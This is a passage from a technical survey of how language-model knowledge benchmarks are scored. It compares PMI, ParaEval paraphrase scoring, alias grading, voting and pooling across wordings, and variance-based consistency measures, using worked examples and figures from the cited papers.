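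Wiegreffe and colleagues also found a new form of competition in PMI. An answer that fits many questions has a high probability after the neutral prompt, so dividing by that probability lowers its score. In a geography test, this could count against "Paris" because it is the answer to so many questions. PMI nearly always helped when the prompt did not show the options, but it often hurt the strongest models when the prompt did show them. On MMLU with lettered options and eight examples, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 67.4% to 53.2%.

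Researchers have not settled on one scoring rule. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared raw, character-normalised and PMI scores by how well they tracked models during training. Character normalisation had a slight edge for 26 small models, winning 55% of comparisons. PMI won 66% of comparisons on separating models from chance, but only 18% on showing steady progress as training continued. With three larger models, PMI's win rate on separating models from chance fell to 17%.

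*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses character normalisation for ARC-Easy but PMI for ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the same exam. This fits what Holtzman and colleagues found, but it makes scores on the two halves not directly comparable. The choice of rule can change many individual answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the best option only about 60% of the time.

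### ParaEval

Normalisation adjusts the score of a single string. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, went back to listing several forms of each answer. To test whether this gives fairer scores, they needed models that had learned the same facts in different words.

They trained English and Spanish models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch. The Spanish training text was a machine translation of the English text. Each language had its own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), designed so that tokens covered about the same number of characters in both languages. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but mostly kept the content. If the models have learned equally well, any gap between their scores should come from the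 test.

These are the scores of the 1-billion-parameter models on ARC-Easy, each in its own language:

| Scoring method | English model | Spanish model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Divided by number of characters | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Divided by number of tokens | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| PMI | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Generated answer, exact match | 33.1% | 33.2% |

No form of normalisation closed the gap, but it disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. Janeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the models know about the same amount.

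However, the prompts also differed. The raw scores came from prompts with no solved examples and the English labels "Question" and "Answer", even for the Spanish model. The generated answers came from prompts with five solved examples in the model's own language. Spanish labels alone reduced the raw gap from 5.3 to 4.0 points, and adding five examples reduced it to 1.8. So better prompts removed about two thirds of the gap without rephrasing any answers. Janeiro and colleagues use the better prompts in their main experiments, so the gaps they try to close there are smaller.

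#### Rephrasing right and wrong answers separately

Janeiro and colleagues next replaced only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase. This raised accuracy by about 8 points on ARC-Easy for the smallest English model and by about 14 points on ARC-Challenge for the larger two. Rephrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. They conclude that many errors come from mismatched phrasing rather than missing knowledge.

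The experiment cannot show that, because it paraphrases only the correct answers, which gives them more chances to be selected. On MMLU, the smallest English model scored 33.3% with the original options, where guessing would give 25%, and 62.5% when paraphrases of the correct answers were added.

A model with no knowledge would get roughly that score. Each answer had up to six forms, counting the original. If the correct answer has six forms and the three wrong answers have one each, a model that ranks all nine strings at random puts a form of the correct answer first 6 times out of 9, or 67% of the time. When every option had paraphrases, the model scored 34.0%, so nearly all of the 29-point gain came from giving the correct answer extra chances to rank first. Janeiro and colleagues warn that rephrasing only the correct answer inflates scores.

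#### Giving every option its best form

ParaEval, their actual method, rephrases every option and scores each by its most probable form:

score(option i) = the highest log P(form | q) among the forms of option i

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases. It first answered the question in its own words, which supplied an extra form if the answer was correct, and then rephrased all the options at different lengths. A program removed duplicates and any paraphrase that matched a form of another option. Two annotators checked 20 paraphrases per language and accepted 19 in English and all 20 in Spanish.

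Janeiro and colleagues report that ParaEval reduced the gaps by 14% to 96%. These are some of the gaps between the English and Spanish models, in percentage points:

| Test | Parameters | Original options | ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1 billion | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 8 billion | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 2.68 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 8 billion | 3.40 | 0.40 |

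The model trained on back-translated English gave a similar result. On ARC-Easy, its gap with the model trained on ordinary English fell from 2.3 points to 0.1. Both models were tested in English, so a difference between languages cannot explain the original gap.

The reductions were often smaller for existing models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. GPT-OSS 120B's gap between English and Spanish on MMLU fell only from 7.2 to 6.7 points, about 7%, which is below the reported range. Nobody trained these models on the same content in both languages, so they may know more in English, and it is unclear how much of the gap is false.

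The choice of paraphrasing model mattered too. With paraphrases by Gemini, the HellaSwag gap for the 8-billion-parameter models barely changed, from 1.6 points to 1.5. On ARC and MMLU, all three paraphrasing models reduced the gaps.

### Whether one good form shows knowledge

Janeiro and colleagues justify the best-form rule by arguing that a model has the knowledge if it gives a high probability to at least one reasonable wording of the answer. But ParaEval only checks which option has the most probable form, so a model that guesses will still get a quarter of four-option questions right. The smallest English model scored only nine points above that on MMLU.

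A string can be probable because it is short or common. In one ARC-Easy question, the correct answer, "the direction of the motion", has a log-probability of −7.2. A wrong option, "the amount of distance traveled during motion", scored −20.8, but its paraphrase "distance traveled" scored −4.4 and won. When an answer wins because of a shorter wording, the win is not good evidence of what the model believes, whether the answer is right or wrong.

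Janeiro and colleagues checked whether ParaEval favours short options. It chose the shortest option in 33.8% of the English questions, the same as standard scoring, and always choosing the shortest would have scored about 25%. But length still affected the main result. With character-normalised scores, ParaEval reduced the ARC-Easy gap only from 4.3 to 2.5 points.

Some paraphrases also add information. In a question about identifying minerals, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-probability of −28.9. The paraphrase "Streak test" scored highest, at −10.6. The original option tests whether a model knows the procedure, but a model could choose the paraphrase after learning only that a streak test identifies minerals.

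ParaEval also turns right answers into wrong ones. On ARC-Easy, it did this to 149 of the English model's answers, while turning 102 wrong answers into right ones. In one case, the correct "They slow down" had beaten "They speed up" by −9.9 to −12.5. After rephrasing, "Their speed increases" narrowly beat "Their speed decreases", by −8.1 to −8.2. The model had apparently learned little about which was true, and the original wording had hidden this. ParaEval is useful for finding such cases and for comparing models that learned different phrasings, but it is weaker evidence that a particular model has learned a particular fact.

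#### Maximum, sum and average

Janeiro and colleagues also compared the best-form rule with the sum of the forms' probabilities and the average of their log-probabilities. These are the gaps between English and Spanish on ARC-Easy (1 billion parameters) and ARC-Challenge (3 and 8 billion), in percentage points:

| Rule | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form only | 2.30 | 1.88 | 0.80 |
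| Best form | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Sum of forms | 0.58 | 1.37 | 1.11 |
| Average log-probability | 4.84 | 5.97 | 4.10 |

The average did worst because one unlikely form can lower it sharply. In the New York example, averaging the logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which is 0.14. If the examiner adds "the Big Apple" with a probability of 0.0001, the mean drops to 0.02, although the model's support for New York has not fallen. ParaEval deliberately includes long paraphrases, which usually have low probabilities.

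The choice between the best form and the sum is less clear. The best form left smaller gaps on ARC, but the English models scored slightly higher with the sum. On HellaSwag, the two rules gave nearly the same results. In the 1-billion-parameter tests, the standard deviation between training runs reached 0.9 points, so differences of about half a point mean little.

An average measures whether a model gives high probability to all the phrasings. Janeiro and colleagues argue that a sum does too, but a single form can make the sum high. For a test of factual recall, the sum seems the better choice when the list of forms is nearly complete and the examiner has dealt with overlaps such as "New York" and "New York City". When the lists are patchy, scoring only the best form is safer because the result depends less on how many forms are listed.

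### Grading answers the model writes itself

Chatbots write their answers, and some companies do not reveal token probabilities, so the examiner has to decide whether a written answer means the same as the answer key. The simplest way is to list the accepted names, or aliases, for every answer. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of medical answers, adds known synonyms to each term in the key and in the model's answer, and counts a match if the two sets overlap. Each term in the answer can match only once, so repeating a term in different words does not raise the score.

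With longer lists of accepted answers, fewer correct answers are rejected. Janeiro and colleagues expanded the lists for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and also switched to prompts with five examples in the model's own language. The smallest English model's score rose from 7.0% to 9.2%, and the smallest Spanish model's rose from 4.8% to 9.1%. Because both changes were made together, these figures don't show how much each contributed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a gap of 4.4 points remained. It fell below 2 points when three language models judged the answers instead, so the lists were probably still missing correct forms.

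Aliases can also be too broad. "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and "New York" may mean the city or the state. An alias that is correct for one question can be wrong for another, so alias lists should be made for each question, not just for each name.

A language model used as a grader can take the question into account and recognise forms of an answer that nobody listed. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a model ten answers to a question and tells it to group those with the same meaning. Under its instructions, "Mount Everest" and "Everest" are the same answer, and expressions of doubt such as "I think" are ignored. "Paris" and "The capital of France" also count as equivalent, which makes sense if the question is where the Eiffel Tower is. But if the question is "What is the capital of France?", a grader following this rule could accept an answer that only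 repeats the question.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and judges whether each group is correct. The share of samples in a group estimates the total probability of all its forms, so no list of forms is needed. The estimate is unreliable when the sample is small. With the probabilities from the New York example, Boston would appear at least as often as New York in about 35% of samples of ten answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (2026) notes that the grouping can also introduce errors.

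Even reading off a multiple-choice answer can go wrong. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people identify the intended answer in 1,000 responses from eight small models, then compared their labels with those of automatic methods. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Method | No required format | Reasoning before the answer | Required format |
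|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable first letter | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| Search for fixed text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| xFinder-Llama, a model trained to extract answers | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

All the automatic methods did well when the prompt required a fixed format, and worse when models wrote freely. This can change a study's conclusion. On a corrected version of MMLU, pattern matching gave average accuracies of 57.6% when models reasoned first and 57.7% when they had to use a fixed format, so reasoning seemed to make no difference. The trained extractor gave 60.3% and 58.0%, a difference of 2.3 points in favor of reasoning. Pattern matching had found no answer in 8.2% of the responses that began with reasoning.

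Like bad rewordings, grading errors add up over many wordings and make a model look inconsistent. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random, a model that answers all eight wordings of a question correctly has a 15% chance of at least one rejection. Examiners can partly avoid this by grading each distinct answer to a question only once, so that "NYC" gets the same mark wherever it appears. Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so it helps to ask for a short answer in every wording.

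## Combining answers across wordings into one score

After marking the answers, the examiner has a table with a row for each fact and a column for each wording. There are several ways to turn this table into one score, and they can give very different results. In this made-up example, the right answers are New York, Canberra, Ulm and Ouagadougou:

| Fact | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
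|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Empire State Building | New York | New York | New York | New York | New York |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Einstein's birthplace | Munich | Ulm | Berlin | Ulm | Zurich |
| Capital of Burkina Faso | no answer | no answer | no answer | Ouagadougou | no answer |

### What each rule measures

Let N be the number of facts and k the number of wordings per fact. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers wording j of fact i correctly, and 0 if its answer is wrong or missing. Three of the rules are then:

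average accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ (xᵢ₁ + … + xᵢₖ) ÷ k

any-wording accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ max(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₖ)

every-wording accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₖ)

A majority vote uses the answers themselves. It takes the most common answer to each fact and compares it with the key:

majority-vote accuracy = (1/N) × (number of facts whose most common answer is right)

| Rule | Question it answers | Score in the example |
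|---|---|---|
| Single-wording accuracy | How often is the model right in this particular wording? | 25% to 75%, depending on the wording |
| Average accuracy | How often is it right in a wording picked at random? | 55% |
| Majority vote | How often is its most common answer right? | 75% |
| Any-wording accuracy | For how many facts does at least one wording work? | 100% |
| Every-wording accuracy | For how many facts do all the wordings work? | 25% |

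Which of these scores to use depends on the purpose. Average accuracy is closest to what users would experience if they phrased questions the way the examiner does. Every-wording accuracy matters when a single failure has serious consequences. Any-wording accuracy gives the highest estimate of what the model has learned, though lucky guesses can inflate it.

Averaging also makes the scores of individual questions more dependable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 set-ups that differed in wording, option order and number of solved examples. It measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that another draw of set-ups would give each question the same score. For four small Qwen models, reliability was 0.36 to 0.65 with one set-up and 0.95 to 0.98 with all 32. These figures fit the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory:

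reliability with k set-ups = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability with one set-up. By this formula, five set-ups would give these models a reliability of 0.74 to 0.90.

### Voting on answers or on marks

Only two of the five answers on Einstein's birthplace are "Ulm", but "Ulm" wins the vote because the three wrong answers are all different. If the examiner instead grades each answer and takes the majority grade, the question is marked wrong by three to two, and the score for the whole table falls from 75% to 50%. This method also needs the answer key, so it can describe a model's performance but cannot help a user choose an answer.

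A stricter vote accepts an answer only if enough wordings agree on it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses such rules to combine five models, and they can also be applied to five wordings. If at least three answers must match, the example gives two right answers (New York and Canberra), no wrong ones and two abstentions. If four must match, only New York is accepted. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately shows this trade-off.

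The examiner must also decide whether to count missing answers. If "no answer" counts as a vote, it wins for Burkina Faso by four to one. *KohakuRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from documents, can drop blanks before counting. Doing so here would let "Ouagadougou" win with a single vote and raise the example's score to 100%. But if the one answer had been "Bamako", the same rule would have turned an abstention into an error.

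Voting can be useful. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), models answered several interpretations of each question, and the majority answer usually scored above or close to the best single interpretation.

### Pooling probabilities before choosing

A vote treats a narrow win and a clear win alike. If the examiner has the model's probabilities, an alternative is to average them over the wordings and then choose the answer with the highest average:

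pooled score(a) = (1/k) × [P(a | q₁) + … + P(a | qₖ)]

Suppose the model in the example gave these average probabilities:

| Fact | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Pooled choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Empire State Building | New York, 0.80 | Chicago, 0.05 | right |
| Capital of Australia | Canberra, 0.29 | Sydney, 0.60 | wrong |
| Einstein's birthplace | Ulm, 0.31 | Munich, 0.14 | right |
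| Capital of Burkina Faso | Ouagadougou, 0.12 | Bamako, 0.03 | right |

Pooling also scores 75%, the same as the majority vote, but the set of facts counted as correct is different. Canberra leads by 0.45 to 0.40 in three wordings and trails by 0.05 to 0.90 in two, so it wins the vote but not the pool. Ouagadougou wins the pool because only city names are compared, which leaves out the model's tendency to decline to answer. Pooling can even select an answer that ranked first in none of the wordings, if it was a close second in all of them.

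The examiner can also average the logarithms (the geometric mean), which penalises an answer that is very unlikely in any one wording. The DirectX figures from Jiang and colleagues show that the choice can matter:

| Wording | Microsoft (right) | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | 11% | 35% |
| DirectX is created by ___ | 11% | 10% |
| ___ released the DirectX | 17% | at most 4% |
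| Ordinary mean | 13% | 15% to 16% |
| Geometric mean | 13% | at most 11% |

Intel has the higher ordinary mean because it scored high on one wording, but Microsoft has the higher geometric mean because Intel scored low on the third. Jiang and colleagues found that averaging logarithms, as the geometric mean does, generally worked better for their prompts.

This is consistent with the results for answer forms, where averaging logarithms did worst. A rare name for a city can be improbable even when the model gives the city's common name a high probability. When the wordings are equivalent and the answer form stays the same, a very low probability under one wording is better evidence against the answer.

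### LPAQA

Research on combining prompts for factual recall goes back to a 2019 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which introduced a prompt collection called LPAQA (LM Prompt And Query Archive) covering 41 relations. To create prompts, they found Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact and extracted the words that connect them. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They kept up to 40 prompts of each kind per relation.

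They then ranked the prompts by accuracy on a separate set of training facts and tried three ways of using them. One used only the best prompt, and another averaged the log-probabilities from the best few. The third learned a weight for each prompt:

score(a) = w₁ × log P(a | prompt₁) + … + w_T × log P(a | prompt_T)

The T weights are positive and add up to 1. Each relation has its own weights, chosen to make the right answers in the training set as probable as possible. These are the results with mined and hand-written prompts together:

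| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Average of the best three | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Learned weights | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| At least one prompt right | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Learned weights raised BERT-base's accuracy by 8.5 points. Any-wording accuracy, shown in the last row, was another 13 points higher. Adding prompts to the simple average did not always help. BERT-base's accuracy fell to 35.1% with five prompts instead of three.

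Some of the 8.5-point gain seems to come from doing better on common answers, so not all of it can count as recovered knowledge. Many relations have a few very common answers, and always giving the most common one would score 22.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, the same method raised accuracy by only 3.8 points, from 22.8% to 26.6%.

The learned weights also relied partly on mined prompts that were not paraphrases. For religion, the second-highest weight went to "[Y] tirthankara [X]", where "tirthankara" means a kind of Jain teacher. With only the hand-written prompts and their paraphrases, learned weights raised BERT-base's score to 37.3%. This 6.2-point gain is better evidence of the effect of rewording, although it also depends on weights learned from known answers.

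### Measuring agreement without an answer key

All these accuracy scores require an answer key. Without one, an evaluator can still measure how much a model's answers agree across wordings. *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023) used disagreement between answers to reworded questions to detect questions that a model could not answer.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, turned agreement into a measure they call memory strength. They asked each question in seven paraphrases and had a language model group the answers by meaning. If n is the number of paraphrases and n_c the number of answers in group c, then

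memory strength = Σ_c (n_c ÷ n) × log(n_c ÷ n)

This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The maximum is 0, when all the answers agree. With natural logarithms, seven different answers give −1.95.

Li and colleagues found that when memory strength was high, models more often kept their own answer after reading a passage that contradicted it. GPT-4 kept its own answer for almost half of the questions in Natural Questions. But like ParaRel's consistency measure, memory strength ignores correctness, so a model that wrongly answered "Sydney" to all five wordings would get a perfect score of 0.

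Refusals can also distort the score. In the example, memory strength is 0 for the Empire State Building, −0.67 for Australia and −1.33 for Einstein. If refusals count as a group of their own, Burkina Faso scores −0.50. That implies stronger memory of its capital than of Australia's, even though the model refused to name Burkina Faso's capital in four of five wordings. Examiners should therefore report refusals separately.

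Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested whether agreement across wordings is a good estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Models chose from a fixed list of answers in five wordings per fact. One estimate was the share of wordings that gave the selected answer. Another added up the model's probabilities for that answer in only the wordings that gave it, then divided by five. Kissling and colleagues compared the estimates by Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Including probabilities lowered Qwen3.5 9B's score from 0.153 to 0.095, and it lowered the other models' scores too.

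This is partly because the second estimate equals the first multiplied by a probability, so it can never be higher, and lower estimates suit overconfident models. Kissling and colleagues also selected the model's least confident answer, so the result may not apply to majority votes.

They found that an entropy estimate also did poorly, but this is weak evidence about Li and colleagues' measure. The version they tested averages the probabilities within each group of answers, so it ignores how many votes each group received. A four-to-one split and a three-to-two split get the same score if the average probabilities are the same.

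### Stable averages, unstable answers

The broadest comparison of the combination rules is by Faghih and colleagues, who tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. For most models and benchmarks, average accuracy was within five points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference was 7.3 points, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500. These are some of the factual results:

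| Benchmark and model | Original wording | Average | Majority mark | Every wording | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 14.8% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 37.8% | 16.9% | 63.0% |
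| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 85.7% |

The first three score columns are close together, but the last two are far apart. GPT-4.1 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording, but only a quarter in every wording. The widest gap in the table is 46 points, for Qwen-3 4B on TruthfulQA.

Many individual marks changed even where the averages did not. The mismatch rate, the share of questions whose mark in the original wording differs from the majority mark, reached about 23%. One of the highest rates was for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was exactly the same by both measures. Of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, 33.8% lost their "right" mark in the vote. Of the others, 6.9% gained one. Because the second group was much larger, the losses and gains cancelled out:

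losses: 16.9% × 33.8% = 5.7% of all questions

gains: 83.1% × 6.9% = 5.7% of all questions

Together these account for only about half of the 23.1% mismatch rate. As on SimpleQA, the rest must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47% of question sets received conflicting marks, but the true maximum is probably higher. Any question that counts towards any-wording accuracy but not every-wording accuracy must have conflicting marks. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 69.0% on any-wording accuracy and 29.8% on every-wording accuracy, so at least 39.2% of its questions had conflicting marks, but the published rate is 30.8%.

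The mathematical results have a similar problem. The paper gives GPT-4.1's every-wording accuracy on GSM8K as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. The lower figure fits better because, with an any-wording accuracy of 96.5%, it implies conflicts in 26.5% of questions, which matches the conflict rates in the same table.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length before answering also improved consistency on average, but not on SimpleQA, where it raised the mismatch rate for four of the six model sizes. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 4.2% to 3.8%. Long reasoning seems to help little when a question depends on recalling an obscure fact.

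### How the number of wordings affects the score

Adding wordings can never lower any-wording accuracy or raise every-wording accuracy. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, and the results are independent, it will get every wording right 77% of the time with five wordings and 60% of the time with ten. These scores are therefore not comparable between sets with different numbers of wordings.

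Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use formulas that solve the same problem for repeated runs of one prompt. Applied to wordings, they give the chance that k wordings, drawn at random from n, all work or include at least one that works. If c of the n wordings work,

every-of-k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

any-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Three of the five wordings of the question about Australia's capital get the correct answer. With k = 2, the fact therefore scores C(3, 2) ÷ C(5, 2) = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 if both chosen wordings must work, and 1 − C(2, 2) ÷ C(5, 2) = 1 − 1 ÷ 10 = 0.9 if at least one must work. An examiner can use the same k for all questions, even if some have eight wordings and others twelve.

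Requiring every run to be right can greatly magnify small differences between models. Kelly and colleagues tested the newest models on simple tasks, most of them involving images, with four variants of each task and four runs per variant. The variants did not always have the same answer, so this was not a test of factual recall. The top five models solved every task at least once, but got all 16 runs right on only 80.5% to 92.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in single-run accuracy and by 29.4 points when all 16 runs had to be right.

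A low every-wording score can come from a few scattered errors and does not necessarily mean that the model is erratic on most questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four runs of a variant right 93.8% of the time. If failures on different variants were independent, it would get all four variants right 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴), close to the 80.5% it achieved.

### What abstentions do to the scores

An abstention lowers average accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, and it can win a majority vote. It doesn't lower any-wording accuracy if another wording gets a correct answer, but a single abstention fails the question under every-wording accuracy. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, yet counting those refusals as correct would have raised its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

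Small changes to a prompt can also change how often a model abstains. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) reports one test in which changing the blank spaces in a prompt reduced the abstention rate from 99.4% to 81.2%. Such shifts can change average accuracy even if the model is no better or worse at the questions it attempts.

Something like this happened on SimpleQA. The last column below is the share of attempted answers that were right, calculated from Faghih and colleagues' figures:

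| Model and wordings | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 9.1% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5, all wordings | 7.1% | 27.8% | 65.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o, original | 19.8% | 24.4% | 55.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o, all wordings | 17.4% | 19.1% | 63.6% | 47.7% |

Averaged over all wordings, both models gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their attempts were at least as accurate as before. The drop in right answers came mainly from the models attempting fewer questions when the wording changed, rather than from a loss of knowledge.

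### Does self-paraphrasing recover knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues interpret the gap between any-wording accuracy and accuracy on the original wording as knowledge that models have but often fail to retrieve. They tried to recover some of this knowledge with self-paraphrasing. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of a question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one answer or say that it did not know.

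On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more right answers with this prompt. Faghih and colleagues conclude that it can partly recover latent knowledge. But most of the models also attempted many more questions:

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right among attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 18.9% → 15.3% |
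| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44.1% → 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45.0% → 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9.3% → 9.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5.3% → 5.0% |

GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7 points. This would help a user only if a wrong answer did less than about a ninth as much harm as a right answer did good. The accuracy of attempted answers fell for four of the seven models, and the simplest explanation is that the prompt made those models more willing to guess.

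When a prompt leads a model to attempt more questions and accuracy among attempts falls, the rise in right answers is not good evidence that the prompt recovered knowledge. The prompt may still have recovered some. A model probably answers the questions it finds easiest first, so extra attempts would tend to be less accurate even if some of them drew on real knowledge.

GPT-4.1's results are the strongest evidence for Faghih and colleagues' claim. Its right answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by only 0.2, so the improvement probably did not come from a greater willingness to guess. But the paraphrases may not have caused it either, because the new prompt also had the model write more text before answering. A fairer comparison would hold the abstention rate constant and include a prompt that asks for the same amount of preliminary text without paraphrases.

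## How much of the error comes from wording

Two models can have the same average accuracy of 80% and fail in different ways. One might answer correctly in every wording for 80 facts out of 100 and in no wording for the other 20. The other might answer correctly for all 100 facts, but only in four wordings out of five. Rewording the question could correct any of the second model's errors but none of the first's.

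Most models fall somewhere in between. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger measure where a model falls by splitting the variance of its marks into a part due to wording and a part due to differences between questions.

### Splitting the variance

Let θᵢ be the share of fact i's wordings that the model answers correctly, and let A be its average accuracy, the mean of θᵢ over all facts. A mark that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). All the marks together therefore have a variance of A(1 − A), and the marks for fact i have a variance of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ). The law of total variance connects the two:

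A(1 − A) = mean of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) + mean of (θᵢ − A)²

total variance = variance within facts + variance between facts

The two terms on the right sum to A − A² because the first equals A minus the mean of θᵢ² and the second equals the mean of θᵢ² minus A². The variance within facts is zero if rewording never changes a mark. Dividing this variance by the total variance gives the wording share.

Srikanth and colleagues mainly report a related measure, paraphrastic consistency. This is the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of the same fact get the same mark, whether right or wrong:

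consistency = mean of [θᵢ² + (1 − θᵢ)²] = 1 − 2 × mean of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)

The marks can differ in two ways, right then wrong or wrong then right, each with probability θᵢ(1 − θᵢ), so consistency is one minus twice the variance within facts.

At 80% accuracy the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The table shows the two extremes and a case in between:

| Pattern of right answers | Within facts | Between facts | Consistency | Wording share |
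|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of facts always right, 20% always wrong | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Every fact right in 80% of its wordings | 0.16 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 70% always right, 20% right in half their wordings, 10% always wrong | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The wording share is a share of variance, not of errors. In the last row, the wording share is only 31%, but half of the errors are on facts that the model gets right in at least one other wording. Kim and colleagues measured a share of errors by counting the wrong answers that at least one equivalent prompt could correct. This count tends to rise with the number of prompts, so it is hard to compare between studies.

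Consistency also depends on accuracy. It cannot fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 0.5 for a model with 50% accuracy but 0.98 for a model with 1%. A model that is nearly always wrong will therefore look very consistent. The wording share adjusts for this:

wording share = (1 − consistency) ÷ [2A(1 − A)]

The wording share also has a weakness at the extremes, since it is undefined when a model gets no answers right and the total variance is zero. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3 0.6B got 0.0% of SimpleQA questions right.

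### Correcting for a small number of wordings

In the earlier example, the model got the four facts right in five, three, two and one of their five wordings. The formulas above give a variance within facts of 0.16 and a consistency of 0.68.

These figures make the model look too consistent. The formula pairs every wording with every wording, including itself, and a wording always agrees with itself. With k wordings, one pair in k is of this kind. The correction is to multiply by k/(k − 1):

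corrected variance within facts = k ÷ (k − 1) × mean of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)

Multiplying 0.16 by 5/4 gives 0.20, and consistency falls to 0.60. Counting only pairs of different wordings also gives a consistency of 0.60. Each of the four facts has ten such pairs, of which 10, 4, 4 and 6 agree, or 24 out of 40.

The choice of wordings also accounts for some of the apparent difference between facts, so the variance between facts falls by the same 0.04. The wording share rises from 65% to 81%, though four facts are far too few for a reliable estimate. The correction matters most when there are few wordings per fact. Without it, an examiner would miss half of the variance within facts when using two wordings per fact, but only a tenth when using ten.

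### Results on reasoning problems

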